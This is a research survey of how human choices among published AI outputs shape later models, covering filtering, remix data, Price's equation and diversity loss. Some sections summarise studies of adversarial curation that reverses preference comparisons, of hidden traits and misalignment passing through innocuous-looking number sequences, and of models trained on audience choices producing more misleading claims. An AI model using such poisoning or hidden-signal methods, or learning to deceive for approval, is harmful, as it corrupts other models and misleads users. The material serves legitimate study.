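Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that strict filters like FineWeb-Edu's remove about 90% of the data, which leaves too little for very long training runs. They recovered some of the loss by combining several classifiers and having language models rephrase existing text. The rephrased text is synthetic data that the developer adds deliberately, without waiting for anyone to publish it.

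Removing duplicates affects selection differently, because the number of copies can reflect how much people valued a text. Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates across all archives at once. In an archive from 2013, this deleted about 90% of the text, and the deleted text was better training data than the text that remained, which contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. A page appears in many archives if it stays online for years or if other sites copy it, so the pages that people kept or copied were apparently better than average. This is modest evidence that human choice improves training data, though it concerns mostly human writing.

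Penedo and colleagues warn that FineWeb's filters probably removed most computer code, and they advise users to add code from other datasets. Selection among published programs therefore reaches later models mainly through those other datasets.

Filters can restore some of the selection that bulk posting dilutes. Suppose, in the example where people chose a tenth of posts, a filter keeps half of the chosen posts and only a tenth of the unselected ones. Chosen posts then make up 36% of the remaining posts, and the preferred kind's share is multiplied by 1.12 instead of 1.03. This works only if the filter can distinguish the two groups. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that FineWeb's filters keep only about 3% of archived pages of automatically generated nonsense. Fluent text that a chatbot produced in bulk is presumably much harder to recognise.

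A developer can also avoid most AI text by using a cut-off date. FineWeb records when each page was crawled, so a developer could keep only pages archived before ChatGPT's release. The second premise would then fail almost completely for this publication loop, but the model would learn nothing from the web about later events. With licensed data, whether AI outputs are included depends on what the licensor accepts, as Firefly's use of Adobe Stock shows.

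The effects of users' choices and the developer's filter multiply. If users publish one kind of page twice as often as another, and the filter keeps it three times as often, the ratio of the first kind to the second grows sixfold. If the filter keeps it half as often, the two effects cancel and the ratio stays the same.

### Tests of recent web crawls

Training similar models on web pages from different years is a more direct way to judge the overall result. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an online report published with the dataset in 2024, included such a comparison. Models trained on the most recent crawls performed strongly, although an indirect measure of AI text had risen steeply in those crawls. *FineWeb* concluded that the test could not show that synthetic text improved the data, but that such text did "not seem to drastically harm it".

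This result is now mainly of historical interest. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 7% of .com pages contained AI text in early 2024, less than a quarter of the share in August 2026. The comparison also could not isolate the effect of AI text, because newer crawls differ in many other ways. For example, they cover newer subjects and may include more pages that discuss the questions used to test the models.

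Later studies have mostly examined the web's text without training models on it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* measures how common AI text is, and *Future of AI Models* (2025) tracks how similar English Wikipedia articles have become to one another. Neither tests whether the changes make the web better or worse as training data.

A stronger test would train models on equal amounts of text from, say, 2021 and 2026, filtered the same way, and compare them on questions that don't depend on recent events. It would also need a version of the 2026 data without the pages that detectors flag, to separate the effect of AI text from that of everything else that changed. Even this test would measure only the average effect of a random mix of bulk posts and carefully chosen ones. To find out what human choice contributes, researchers would have to train one model on outputs that people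 published and another on an equal number that they rejected.

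## What human choice rewards: quality, attention and ease of reuse

Until someone runs such an experiment, the argument's fourth premise, that people publish better outputs than they discard, rests on indirect evidence. One difficulty is that "better" can mean several things. A picture is good if it meets a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction, such as having five fingers on each hand. People like a picture if they approve of it when they see it, share it if they pass it on unchanged, and copy it if they make something new from it. A picture can be popular without being good, and people may share one they dislike.

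These reactions also affect training data differently. A like has no effect unless a developer uses likes as a filter, as OpenAI did with Reddit votes for GPT-2. Sharing creates duplicates, which many developers remove. Copying creates new pictures that resemble the old one, and deduplication is less likely to remove these.

An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 gives the effect on quality when people select for something else. For the large-K update, it is

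change in the average of z = (covariance of w and z) / w̄

where z is any measurable property of an output. The covariance is positive if fitter outputs tend to have a higher z, and negative if they tend to have a lower one. Fisher's theorem is the special case in which z is fitness itself.

Suppose an entomologist rates the anatomical accuracy of the butterflies at 0.9 for photographs, 0.6 for watercolours and 0.3 for cartoons. The first model's butterflies average 0.78. Users prefer cartoons, so the covariance between fitness and accuracy is −0.18, and dividing it by the average fitness of 1.5 gives −0.12. The next model's butterflies therefore average 0.66, although nobody chose a picture because its anatomy was wrong. The same selection may improve other properties, such as humour.

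### Likes and remixes on Artbreeder

Artbreeder is a website where people use AI to combine pictures and text prompts into new pictures. Since April 2024, it has held daily "remix parties", in which the site posts a starting picture and users remix any picture already entered. The site asks them to keep some aspect of the original, add a twist of their own and enter the results they like. Other users can like a picture or remix it, so the site records approval and copying separately.

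Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, analysed 130,882 pictures from 368 parties held over 13 months. They converted each picture into 1,024 numbers using OpenCLIP, a network that places pictures with similar content close together. Another network learned from half of the parties which regions of this space were crowded. A picture from the other half counted as novel if it lay in a region where pictures were rare. They measured complexity by counting the segments that Meta's Segment Anything model found in a picture. This count correlates strongly with how complex people find the picture.

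They then fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, with 15 variables that included the properties of the parent pictures, the size of the party and the time of entry. The published coefficients correspond to these effects:

| One standard deviation more of | Likes | Remixes |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +4% | −1% |
| Complexity | no clear effect | −7% |
| Distance from the parent pictures | −1% | +4% |
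| Time since the party began | −21% | −35% |

Novel pictures drew more likes but slightly fewer remixes, and complex pictures drew clearly fewer remixes. Youngblood and colleagues suggest that artists prefer simple material because it is easier to modify. They compare this to hip-hop, where producers often sample drum breaks, which have rhythm but no melody. The effects of novelty are small, however, and entering a picture early mattered far more.

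Remixes passed traits on fairly well. If a parent picture was one standard deviation above average in complexity, its child was typically 0.44 standard deviations above average, and the figure for novelty was 0.46. Pictures were also slightly more novel when their parents differed more from each other. Pictures with more parents were less novel, perhaps because combining many parents averages out what is unusual about each.

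As the parties went on, the pictures became simpler, less novel and more alike, and many ended up as steampunk scenes or alien architecture. These trends are weak in the fitted model. Complexity fell by only 0.01 standard deviations per standard deviation of time, and rose by about as much with the number of remixing steps since the starting picture. The evidence for common themes comes from looking at the pictures. The themes could reflect the users' tastes, the AI models' training data or the customs of the site.

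The study has other limits. The model explains 43% of the variation in likes but only 9% of the variation in remixes, so most of what makes people remix a picture remains unknown. The instruction to keep some aspect of the original may have steered users away from unusual pictures. The novelty measure also counts incoherent pictures as novel, although the additional likes suggest that many novel pictures were good. Most importantly for the fourth premise, the data contain only the pictures users entered, not the ones they discarded.

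Nobody in the study retrained a model on these pictures. But a developer who collected them all would get one copy of a picture that everyone liked and nobody remixed, and dozens of variations of a picture that many people remixed. If a line of pictures always stayed one standard deviation simpler than average and got 7% more remixes at each step, it would have about twice as many descendants as an average line after ten steps. The real effect would be smaller because pictures inherit only part of their parents' simplicity. Still, ease of reuse can influence a training set even if nobody thinks simple pictures are better.

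### Filters with access to the right answer

The best evidence that selection improves models comes from experiments in which programs chose the outputs. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate in 60% of cases. The candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was that accurate only 19% of the time. The model therefore often produced an accurate answer without ranking it first.

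They proved a condition for when an imperfect filter is good enough. It concerns a simple classifier that has to choose between two labels and learns from an unlimited number of examples labelled by another model. Training succeeds if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

1 / (1 + share of wrong labels kept / share of right labels kept)

Right labels therefore have to outnumber wrong ones after filtering. A filter that keeps 80% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones, as GPT-5.4 did with basketball scores, would meet this condition with up to 87% of labels wrong before filtering. The user who publishes 90% of correct drafts and 80% of drafts with a subtle error would meet it only if no more than about 53% of the drafts had such an error.

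A bare majority is enough here because the classifier always outputs the label to which it assigns the higher probability. A generative model samples its answers, so it also reproduces errors that appear in a minority of its training texts. If 30% of the published texts about a battle give the wrong year, a model that fits them perfectly will give the wrong year 30% of the time. People's choices therefore have to be more reliable for a generative model than for the theorem's classifier.

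For the eigenvalues, the filter was a program that compared each answer with the exact solution. Without it, a new model trained on 10 million synthetic examples did worse than the old one, which had learned from only 200,000 correct ones. With the filter, accuracy nearly doubled. A filter that let through about half of the wrong answers was already enough to help.

Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on an eighth of a large dataset of news articles and their summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They selected the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with those written by professionals. A model trained on this selection beat one trained on the complete set of human summaries. Llama 3, a newer model, wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but was hardly better than chance at choosing among Llama 2's. Llama 2 was better at choosing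 among its own summaries, probably because it picked articles that were easy to learn from.

In *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect*, Adapala (2025) repeated the process over five generations. Google's Gemma 2B summarised scientific papers, and a program kept the summaries whose wording overlapped enough with the reference summaries. The final score on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap, was 0.1746, the same as the original model's. The reported improvement of 6.6% is measured from a low point after the first round of filtering. Performance fell by 3.5% without a filter and by 4.2% with a filter that discarded the same number of summaries at random. Two other measures improved slightly with the overlap filter, so it prevented a decline more than it produced an improvement.

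It is also unclear how strict the filter was. To imitate careless feedback, it accepted some summaries below the threshold. The paper calls the probability of this small, but its formula, 1 minus the model's average ROUGE-L score, would make it about 83%. People took part only at the end, when two of them rated 30 summaries without knowing which model had written them. On a five-point scale, they gave the filtered model 4.5 for factual accuracy and the unfiltered one 3.8.

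In both papers, the filters that worked best compared outputs with an exact solution or a reference summary. A programmer can make a similar check by running a program before posting it, but someone picking the funniest of four pictures has no such check. The experiments therefore support the fourth premise for outputs that people can check, but are weaker evidence about choices that depend on taste.

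### When approval and accuracy conflict

Research on human writing gives some support to the LessWrong post's remark that anger spreads better than beauty. In 2012, the marketing researchers Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman reported that New York Times articles that evoked anger or awe were more likely to make the paper's most-emailed list, while sad ones were less likely to. People thus seem to share what stirs them, which can favour beautiful pictures as well as infuriating ones.

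In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a language model learns from an audience's choices. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters, wrote two versions of each sales pitch for an electronic product, campaign statement for a political candidate and social media post about a news article. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom picked a version. El and Zou then fine-tuned the writing model on the versions the majority picked and discarded the others. This resembles one generation of the publication loop with K = 2, except that the audience chose instead of the person who posts.

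Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for false or misleading claims:

| Task | Model | Audience prefers trained model | Misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
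| Social media posts | Qwen | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

Misleading texts became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Populist language in the campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 24% for Llama. In a version of the experiment where the models also learned to predict the audience's comments, the share of misleading social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen, an increase of 188.6% and the paper's most striking figure.

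The paper's abstract is slightly misleading about other results because it pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share for Llama with a 22.3% increase in disinformation for Qwen.

Approval and accuracy can conflict. In one example, the description of a case for a sports watch didn't mention the case's material, but after training, a model advertised "soft and flexible silicone". Such a detail makes a pitch more vivid, and the audience had no way to check it. False claims can spread even if the audience doesn't like them, as long as texts with invented details are slightly more appealing on average. The covariance between fitness and accuracy is then negative.

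The main objection is that the audience was simulated. To address this for Llama's sales pitches, El and Zou asked people which of two pitches would make them more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), about as often as the simulated audience did. This confirms that people preferred the trained model's pitches, but not that they did so because of the false claims. El and Zou also acknowledge that real users have other sources of information and may punish fabrications.

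The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with data such as age, education and income, misleading sales pitches still increased by 18% on average, and populist language by 19%. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media became slightly less common.

A more basic problem is that the study compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen texts. Training on model output can increase errors by itself, as the random filter in Adapala's experiment suggests. In the first row of the table, misleading pitches increased by half even though the audience liked the trained model no better than the untrained one, so some of the increase may have little to do with the audience's choices.

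### Saboteurs and other models' users

Selection can also fail by the choosers' own standard. Price's equation helps to explain when saboteurs succeed. Suppose they make a fraction q of all choices, with a fitness v(x) of their own in place of the ordinary users' w(x). For large K, the average fitness by the ordinary users' standard then changes by

(1 − q) · (variance of w) / w̄ + q · (covariance of w and v) / v̄

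in each generation, where v̄ is the average of v. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* proves upper and lower bounds of the same form for any K. If the saboteurs' preferences correlate positively with those of ordinary users, the average keeps rising to its maximum, only more slowly. With a negative correlation, the paper no longer guarantees this.

Sabotage can fail even when the correlation is negative. Suppose the saboteurs reverse the order for butterflies, with a fitness of 4 for photographs, 2 for watercolours and 1 for cartoons. Once nearly all pictures are cartoons, an ordinary user is only a quarter as likely to choose a photograph as a cartoon, but a saboteur is four times as likely. The share of photographs is multiplied by (1 − q)/4 + 4q, which exceeds 1 only if q, the share of choices made by saboteurs, is above 20%. With fewer saboteurs, cartoons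 still take over completely. At 30%, the model settles at 83% cartoons and 17% photographs.

Sabotage was more effective in the paper's experiment with CIFAR-10 images. Simulated users ranked the ten classes, with aeroplanes first, and attackers could reverse 20% of the recorded comparisons between images. The generator still produced a fair number of aeroplanes and cars when attackers reversed comparisons at random, but it produced mostly the least preferred classes when an algorithm picked the most influential comparisons to reverse. Adding real images brought the output closer to the real mix of classes but not to what users preferred.

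Reversing a fifth of the comparisons could have such an effect because the images were chosen by a reward model, a program that learns preferences from comparisons, and it applied what it learned from the reversed ones to other images. The attackers also needed good information about the users' real preferences, which a competing platform could collect from its own users. A filter like LAION's, which relied partly on ratings from a small group, would presumably be easier to sabotage than millions of separate decisions about what to post.

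*When and How Human Curation Backfires* describes how choosing outputs can backfire without bad intentions, as when the users of its warm and cool image generators wanted different things. Choosing can also backfire when users want the same thing, because the data chosen for one model change another model, whose output then feeds back into the first.

Suppose people choose captions that are slightly more accurate but one point less detailed. Choosing them raises a captioning model's accuracy by 0.5 points at first. An image model that learns from these captions draws vaguer pictures. When the captioning model trains on those pictures, it loses 0.8 points of accuracy for each point of detail the captions lost. The net effect on accuracy is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 points, so the captions end up less accurate than if people had chosen fewer such captions.

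In general, if a is the direct effect of the chosen data on a model and M describes how a change in the model affects it after passing through the other one, the total effect is

a + Ma + M²a + M³a + …

provided that the changes die out. Each additional term is a further round of feedback. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* proves that more chosen data help if the direct effect points closely enough in the direction that users want and the feedback distorts it little enough. In the paper's own example with captions and images, the two directions differ by 45 degrees, while the guarantee would require a difference of less than 5. The feedback in that example is so strong, however, that models retrained completely in each round would overshoot more each time and never settle.

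People's choices can also have no effect on the task they care about. In another experiment, one small language model summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Each model improved on the other's kind of text, but its score on its own task barely changed.

Real data limits all these effects. If both models train on enough of it, they always settle, and the final reward differs from the reward for training on real data alone by at most an amount proportional to the share of synthetic data. The reversal is therefore a risk mainly where models learn mostly from each other, as when one company's captioning and image models supply each other's training data.

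### Traits that nobody can see

Darwin's remark that breeders can act only on visible characters applies even more strongly to some traits of language models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls much more often than before, although its new training data never mentioned an animal.

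The same method worked with other animals and with trees. It also worked with misalignment, a tendency to give harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Code and step-by-step solutions to math problems could also carry traits. The researchers found no sign of the traits when they read the data, and language models could not reliably detect them either.

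A user who chooses between two such texts has no reason to prefer the one without the hidden trait. The covariance between fitness and the trait is then zero, so people's choices don't remove the trait, and training passes it on. A hidden trait can also spread because the model has another trait that people like. If a model with a hidden trait writes funnier jokes than other models, people who post its jokes spread the hidden trait too. Geneticists call the equivalent process in genes hitchhiking.

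This generally requires the model that writes the data and the model that learns from them to start from the same base model. Number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two models start with the same parameters, a sufficiently small training step on any output of the first moves the second towards the first. Models with the same origin respond similarly to changes in their parameters, so training one to imitate the other's numbers also brings the rest of its behaviour closer to the other's.

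*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* appeared in Nature in 2026. Nature Asia reports that the researchers acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits and that the mechanism is still unclear.

Later experiments showed exceptions to the condition. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama model was trained on a million number sequences written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Llama model then named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen model trained on the same data named them in 57% to 80%.

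The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. It occurred only with LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small number of additional ones. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. With the same system prompt in training and testing, one model's rate of naming wolves rose from 9% to 50%, but without a system prompt in testing it reached only 13%.

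In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, fine-tuned with LoRA on number sequences produced by the previous generation. The first model mentioned owls in all its test answers, its successor in 56%, and the tenth generation in 21%. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed a shift towards the original preference.

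Hidden traits probably have little influence on new models that developers train from scratch on text from many different systems. They are more likely to have an influence when a company repeatedly fine-tunes the same base model on outputs that its own users have chosen.

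## What repeated selection does to diversity

Hidden traits can spread, and a model's outputs can become more alike, without anyone choosing either. Besides drift and selection, bias in copying narrows the range of outputs, because models reproduce some outputs more readily than others.

To tell the causes apart, suppose ten laboratories start with the same butterfly model and retrain it for many generations. With drift alone, some laboratories end up with photographs and others with cartoons. With selection, all ten end up with whatever their users prefer, and different users would produce a different result. With a strong copying bias, all ten end up with the same kind of picture even if nobody chooses among the outputs.

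A copying bias works like fitness in the formulas, so the two multiply. If models reproduce photographs 1.5 times as readily as cartoons, and users prefer cartoons by a factor of 1.2, the ratio of photographs to cartoons still grows by 25% per generation.

### Narrowing that nobody chose

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, observed a copying bias without any selection. In their experiment, Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. Each run repeated this 100 times, and neither model received further training.

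The researchers wanted very different starting scenes, so they had a language model write prompts and kept replacing the least unusual one until they had 100 varied prompts. They ran each prompt at seven temperatures, for a total of 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents for a fragile peace deal. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then an increasingly luxurious library, and finally a grand room decorated in red.

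Most of the other runs also ended in scenes of this kind. Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions by similarity and found that 12 groups fitted best, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. They call such pictures "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures made successive descriptions differ more, but the runs still ended in the same motifs.

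This loss lowers diversity, D, only slightly, from 0.99 for 100 equally common scenes to 0.92 for 12 equally common motifs. The quantity 1/(1 − D), which ecologists call the effective number of kinds, is easier to interpret because it falls from 100 to 12. The number 12 is approximate, since the researchers found between 14 and 20 groups when they sorted the descriptions from each temperature separately.

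They also tried all combinations of four image generators and four captioning models, with 40 runs each, and the pictures again converged. The captioning model accounted for about 14% of the variation in how much a description changed per step, and the image generator for only 0.2%. This suggests that much of the loss happens when a picture becomes text. A 50-word caption leaves out most of the picture, and the generator fills the gaps with whatever is typical. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic* quotes Hintze attributing the motifs largely to the training data, which reflect what people photograph. It also reports that in runs of up to 1,000 steps, the pictures sometimes switched suddenly from one generic motif to another.

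Elgammal (2026) concludes in *'Visual elevator music'* that the narrowing starts before any retraining and that retraining would amplify it. The experiment supports the first claim but did not test the second. A model trained on published pictures learns from the pictures themselves instead of reconstructing them from short captions, so the copying bias in the publication loop may be much weaker than in the experiment. Human choice can also counteract this bias if users favour unusual pictures more strongly than the models favour generic ones. But users cannot restore a lost subject by choosing among pictures that all lack it.

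### Choosing quality over variety

Many image generators have a setting that makes pictures more typical, which usually improves how they look but reduces their variety. In an early test of selection, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) used such settings to imitate people who cherry-pick good pictures. They expressed the strength of the effect as λ, where 1 means ordinary sampling and 0 means only the most typical outputs. The models are now old, but comparing ordinary sampling with sampling biased toward typical outputs is still useful because it separates the effects of selection from those of drift.

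When researchers repeatedly refit a bell curve to its own samples, drift alone reduces the variance slowly. With 1,000 samples per generation, the variance typically takes about 700 generations to halve. If each model also samples with λ = 0.8, the variance shrinks by a further 20% per generation and halves in just over three. The average also moves less, because its random steps get smaller as the variance shrinks. A preference for typical outputs can therefore preserve quality while destroying variety.

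Alemohammad and colleagues found the same pattern in a face generator and a handwritten-digit generator, training each generation only on the previous one's output. They measured quality by precision and variety by recall, which is roughly the proportion of real images that the generated ones cover. With ordinary sampling, both measures fell over five generations. With λ = 0.7 for the faces and 0.5 for the digits, precision rose but recall fell even faster. In a longer run with ordinary sampling, the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. With λ = 0.8 they stayed legible, but the generator drew each digit almost the same way every time.

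Keeping the original real images in every training set slowed these changes, and enough fresh real images in each generation could prevent them. But in simulations with bell curves, a stronger preference for typical outputs reduced the amount of synthetic data the researchers could add without harming the model.

*When AI Eats Itself* (2024) reports that keeping only high-quality digits reduced diversity. In its experiment with pictures of cats, quality declined along with diversity at a setting of 0.7.

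A setting like λ always favours typical pictures, but people also post pictures because they are strange or funny. The results therefore apply best to users who all want a conventionally good picture. People with different tastes could have a quite different effect.

### When people want different things

The proof by Ferbach and colleagues that a closed loop converges to the best-liked outputs assumes that all choosers share the same preferences. In their 2026 paper on curated data, Falahati and colleagues instead let a share q of all choices follow one taste and the remaining choices follow another. For large K, the update becomes

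p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [q · w₁(x)/w̄₁ + (1 − q) · w₂(x)/w̄₂]

where w₁ and w₂ are the fitness of an output according to each taste, and w̄₁ and w̄₂ are the averages over the current model's outputs.

Suppose cartoon fans make 70% of all choices and watercolour fans make 30%, and each group finds its favourite kind ten times as fit as the other. If watercolours have fallen to 1% of the output, their fitness among watercolour fans is about nine times the average, because nearly all the other output is cartoons. These fans' choices alone multiply the share of watercolours by 0.3 × 10/1.09, or about 2.8. The fans make 30% of the choices however few watercolours the model draws, so each watercolour gains more as watercolours get rarer. Cartoons cannot disappear for the same reason. From any mixed starting point, the model settles at 74% cartoons and 26% watercolours.

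This equation has the same form as the one the geneticist Howard Levene used in 1953 for a species living in several habitats. If each habitat supports a fixed number of survivors, variants suited to different habitats can coexist. Here each taste corresponds to a habitat, and the number of choices based on that taste determines how many outputs it supports.

Let κ be the fitness that each group assigns to the other group's favourite, relative to its own. It is 0.1 in the example. The final share of cartoons is then

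[q(1 + κ) − κ] / (1 − κ)

which equals q when κ is zero. In that case, cartoon fans always pick cartoons, watercolour fans always pick watercolours, and the shares match the shares of choices. Falahati and colleagues proved a more general version for two separate regions of well-liked outputs. If all other outputs die out and the shares settle, the share of the first region lies between (q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂), with a separate κ for each taste. In the example, these bounds are 67% and 78%. They also show that the proportional split is a weighted Nash bargaining solution. Among all mixtures of the two regions, it maximises the product of the groups' gains, each raised to the power of that group's share of choices.

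Both groups' favourites stay in the output only if the groups' tastes differ enough. If each group finds its favourite only twice as fit as the alternative, κ is 0.5, and a group has to make more than κ/(1 + κ), or one third, of all choices to keep its favourite in the output. The 30% who prefer watercolours fall below that threshold, so watercolours would disappear completely.

Even when preferences are strong, a compromise can replace both groups' favourites. Suppose the two groups make the same number of choices, and someone publishes a cartoon painted in watercolour with a fitness of 6 for both groups. If the model draws half cartoons and half watercolours, the average fitness for each group is (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, which is below the hybrid's 6, so the hybrid spreads and eventually replaces both. At a fitness of 5 it would die out. Falahati and colleagues exclude such compromises by assuming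 that every output outside the two favoured regions loses share. In their simulations with simple point clouds, the two favoured regions merged into one compromise when they were less than about 2 units apart.

Preserving variety also requires a large number of options. A choice among K outputs multiplies a style's share by at most K, so watercolours that cartoon fans never pick survive in the long run only if watercolour fans make more than 1/K of all choices. With four pictures, the threshold is a quarter. With two, a minority's favourite always disappears if both groups feel equally strongly. Varied tastes may therefore preserve less variety than the large-K formula suggests when each user chooses among four pictures.

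### Experiments with several tastes

Falahati and colleagues repeated Ferbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with up to five simulated tastes, each for a different class of image, and retrained the generator for 25 rounds. They report entropy, another measure of variety. The last column of this table converts it into the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy.

| Tastes and their shares of choices | FID (lower is better) | Effective number of classes |
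|---|---|---|
| One | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| Two, 30% and 70% | 83.2 | 1.0 |
| Two, 40% and 60% | 80.2 | 2.2 |
| Two, equal | 77.6 | 3.0 |
| Three, equal | 64.2 | 3.9 |
| Four, equal | 44.5 | 5.3 |
| Five, equal | 35.9 | 5.4 |

More tastes preserved more variety, but even five equal tastes left only about half of the original ten classes. Nothing sustained the classes that nobody preferred. The 30% minority also fared worse than the theory suggests for well-separated tastes. A 30% to 70% split would correspond to 1.8 effective classes, but the generator produced practically only one. Having few options per choice could explain this, as could imperfect training.

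In another version, the researchers replaced the simulated tastes with three programs that predict how much people will like a picture, including LAION's aesthetic predictor. The FID ended between 60 and 72 with a single program, between 52 and 58 with pairs, and at about 44 with all three. Although the programs are all designed to predict the same thing, their scores differ enough to preserve some variety.

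They also retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, for 30 rounds. The model generated 500 texts per round, and one program rated their helpfulness while another rated their safety. When only one program selected the training texts, its score improved and the other score got worse. When each program selected half, both scores stayed competitive. The share of distinct word pairs in the output, a simple measure of varied wording, was then about 0.60, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for a single program. Perplexity on other text still worsened, but it rose by about 6 points instead of 8 or 9.

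### When tastes follow the model

All these results assume that people's tastes stay the same while the models change. Wei and colleagues drop this assumption, citing research in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions and AI assistance made people's work more alike. In their mathematical model, one list of numbers describes an output's features and another describes what users currently like. The better the two lists match, the higher the reward. After each generation, users' taste moves a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

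Suppose a model draws 60% photographs and 40% cartoons, and users like both equally at first. Seeing more photographs shifts their taste slightly towards photographs, so they choose more of them. The next model then draws more photographs, and users' taste shifts further. With β = 0.1 and fairly decisive users (a complete preference for photographs would make photographs e⁵, or about 148, times as fit as cartoons), photographs reach 67% in the third generation, 84% in the fifth and 98% in the seventh. Users do come to prefer photographs, but only because photographs started ahead. If cartoons had started at 60%, they would have taken over instead.

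Wei and colleagues proved that, without reference data, any single output can be the end point of this process. If an output starts with a large enough share, and the users' taste is close enough to its features, the combined share of all its rivals shrinks at least geometrically. Choosing among more options speeds this up. The proof requires each rival to have different features, because users cannot distinguish two outputs with the same features.

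With enough reference data, a loop's final state does not depend on where it started. Suppose two loops use the same reference data but have different histories. In each generation, choosing and the resulting shift in taste can multiply the difference between them by at most some factor L. But chosen outputs make up only a share s of each training set, and the shared reference data add no difference, so the factor drops to about s·L. If s·L is below 1, the difference shrinks in every generation, and both loops approach the same final state.

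The proof uses extremely cautious values for L. With users as decisive as in the example, it would require s to be below one in ten billion, but the example needs far less reference data than that. If the reference data contain equal numbers of photographs and cartoons, each kind settles at 50%, whatever its starting share, as long as chosen outputs make up less than about 29% of the training data. When chosen outputs make up half, whichever kind started with the larger share settles at about 73%.

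The experiments provide only limited evidence for this feedback. In the CIFAR-10 runs without real images, the class that simulated users initially preferred took over. But the users' taste moved only 1% of the way towards the output in each round, or at most 18% over 20 rounds, so users whose preferences never changed would have produced nearly the same result. A stricter test would start with neutral users and slightly more images of one class.

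The runs with 90% real images are more informative because they ended in much the same state whichever class users preferred at first. Chosen images made up the other 10% of each training set, far more than the proof covers, yet the process was still stable.

### When a developer and the public take turns

A developer can also choose among outputs before the public sees them. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026; first appeared November 2025) analyses a loop in which the developer and the public take turns selecting. The developer selects outputs according to its own reward and trains the next model on them. The public then selects among the new model's outputs, and its selections join the data for later rounds. Synthetic data eventually make up nearly the whole dataset.

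Let A_O be the set of outputs with the highest reward for the developer (the owner), and A_P the set with the highest reward for the public. The paper distinguishes three regimes:

| Relation between the favourites | What remains in the long run |
|---|---|
| A_O and A_P are the same | The shared favourites |
| A_O and A_P overlap but differ | Only the outputs that are in both |
| A_O and A_P have nothing in common | The outputs in A_O that the public likes best |

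If a developer and the public agree completely, variety disappears quickly, which the paper calls a "consensus trap". If they partly agree, outputs that only one of them ranks highest disappear. If they disagree completely, the developer determines which outputs can survive, and the public chooses among them. In each case, the surviving outputs keep their original proportions relative to each other.

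The paper also contains an impossibility theorem. If A_O and A_P differ, the loop cannot satisfy all three of these conditions:

1. **Full coverage.** Outputs that only one side ranks highest keep a positive share in the long run, for both sides: lim inf p_t(A_O \ A_P) > 0 and lim inf p_t(A_P \ A_O) > 0.
2. **Symmetric influence.** Swapping the two reward functions leaves the final distribution unchanged: p_∞ = Φ(r_O, r_P, p_0) = Φ(r_P, r_O, p_0) for some rule Φ.
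3. **Independence of the starting point.** Any two first models that can produce every output lead to the same final distribution.

For this loop, the theorem follows from the three regimes, because full coverage fails whenever the favourites differ. The paper presents it more broadly, as a limit on any repeated selection based on choices of this type, which seems too strong. Suppose there are only cartoons and watercolours, the developer and the public have opposite preferences of equal strength, and a coin toss decides which of them makes each choice among many options. According to the formula for two tastes, the model settles at 50% of each from any mixed start, and swapping the preferences changes nothing, so all three conditions hold.

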